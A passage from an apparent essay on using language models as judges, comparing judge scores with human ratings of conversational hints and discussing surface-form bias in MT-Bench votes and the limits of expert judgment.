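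The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.127 on one model's hints, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. On hints from two other models, the correlations were 0.185 and 0.264. Random variation in the scores can't explain such low correlations, because when a judge scored the same items twice, the correlation between its first and second scores was 0.672.

However, the two rubrics measured slightly different things. With the original rubric, the judge read the whole conversation, including whether the user went on to use a hint, but with the reconstruction it saw only what came before the hint. The low correlation therefore partly reflects the difference between how useful a hint looked and how useful it proved to be.

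Talukder and Haque also compared hints written with and without the user's profile. People rated the hints with the profile 4.01 out of 5 on average and those without it 3.18. Two different judge models using the reconstructed rubric both preferred the hints without the profile, so their agreement was no sign that they were right. A likely reason is that the prompt for this rubric didn't include the profile. Without it, a name that the user badly needed could look unfounded to the judge, while a bland hint based on the last few sentences looked relevant.

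The human result is also limited because one person gave most of the 1,144 ratings. The original rubric's scores were closest to the human ones, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.67 on two models' hints. But the human raters had used that rubric's five-point scale and seen how the conversations continued, so we would expect their scores to be closer to that rubric's.

### When people are better judges

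People did better than the judges with the hints because they could see what happened next. Experts can also do better when they know something the judge doesn't. For example, a naval officer may notice that a fleet couldn't reach a port in the time a crisis plan allows. Such knowledge matters most when the judge and the model have learned the same mistake. Chauhan expects only a judge with independent training to catch entrenched errors, since a related model may share them. Even an independent judge can miss errors. On GPT-4o's trivia answers, the best judge had an AUROC of 0.65, no better than the best agreement measure, though it caught some different errors.

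Human ratings also depend on how an answer looks. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* reports that classifiers that saw only the surface form of answers could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbots. Longer or better organised answers are often better, so this doesn't prove that fluent writing fooled the voters. But a judge could match about two-thirds of these votes without considering whether the answers were true. A judge's rate of agreement with people should therefore be compared with the rate achieved from surface form alone.

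Expertise doesn't help much with facts that the expert can't see. In the game aboard the ship, even an experienced player who had only the false report of seeing Diana alive would have no reason to doubt it. In the cellar example, the lamp is still on its hook in the kitchen, but a model might describe lamplit steps in all ten samples, and every judge might find the scene vivid. The agreement would show only that the model reliably gives this account, and the ratings would show only that readers think it is good.
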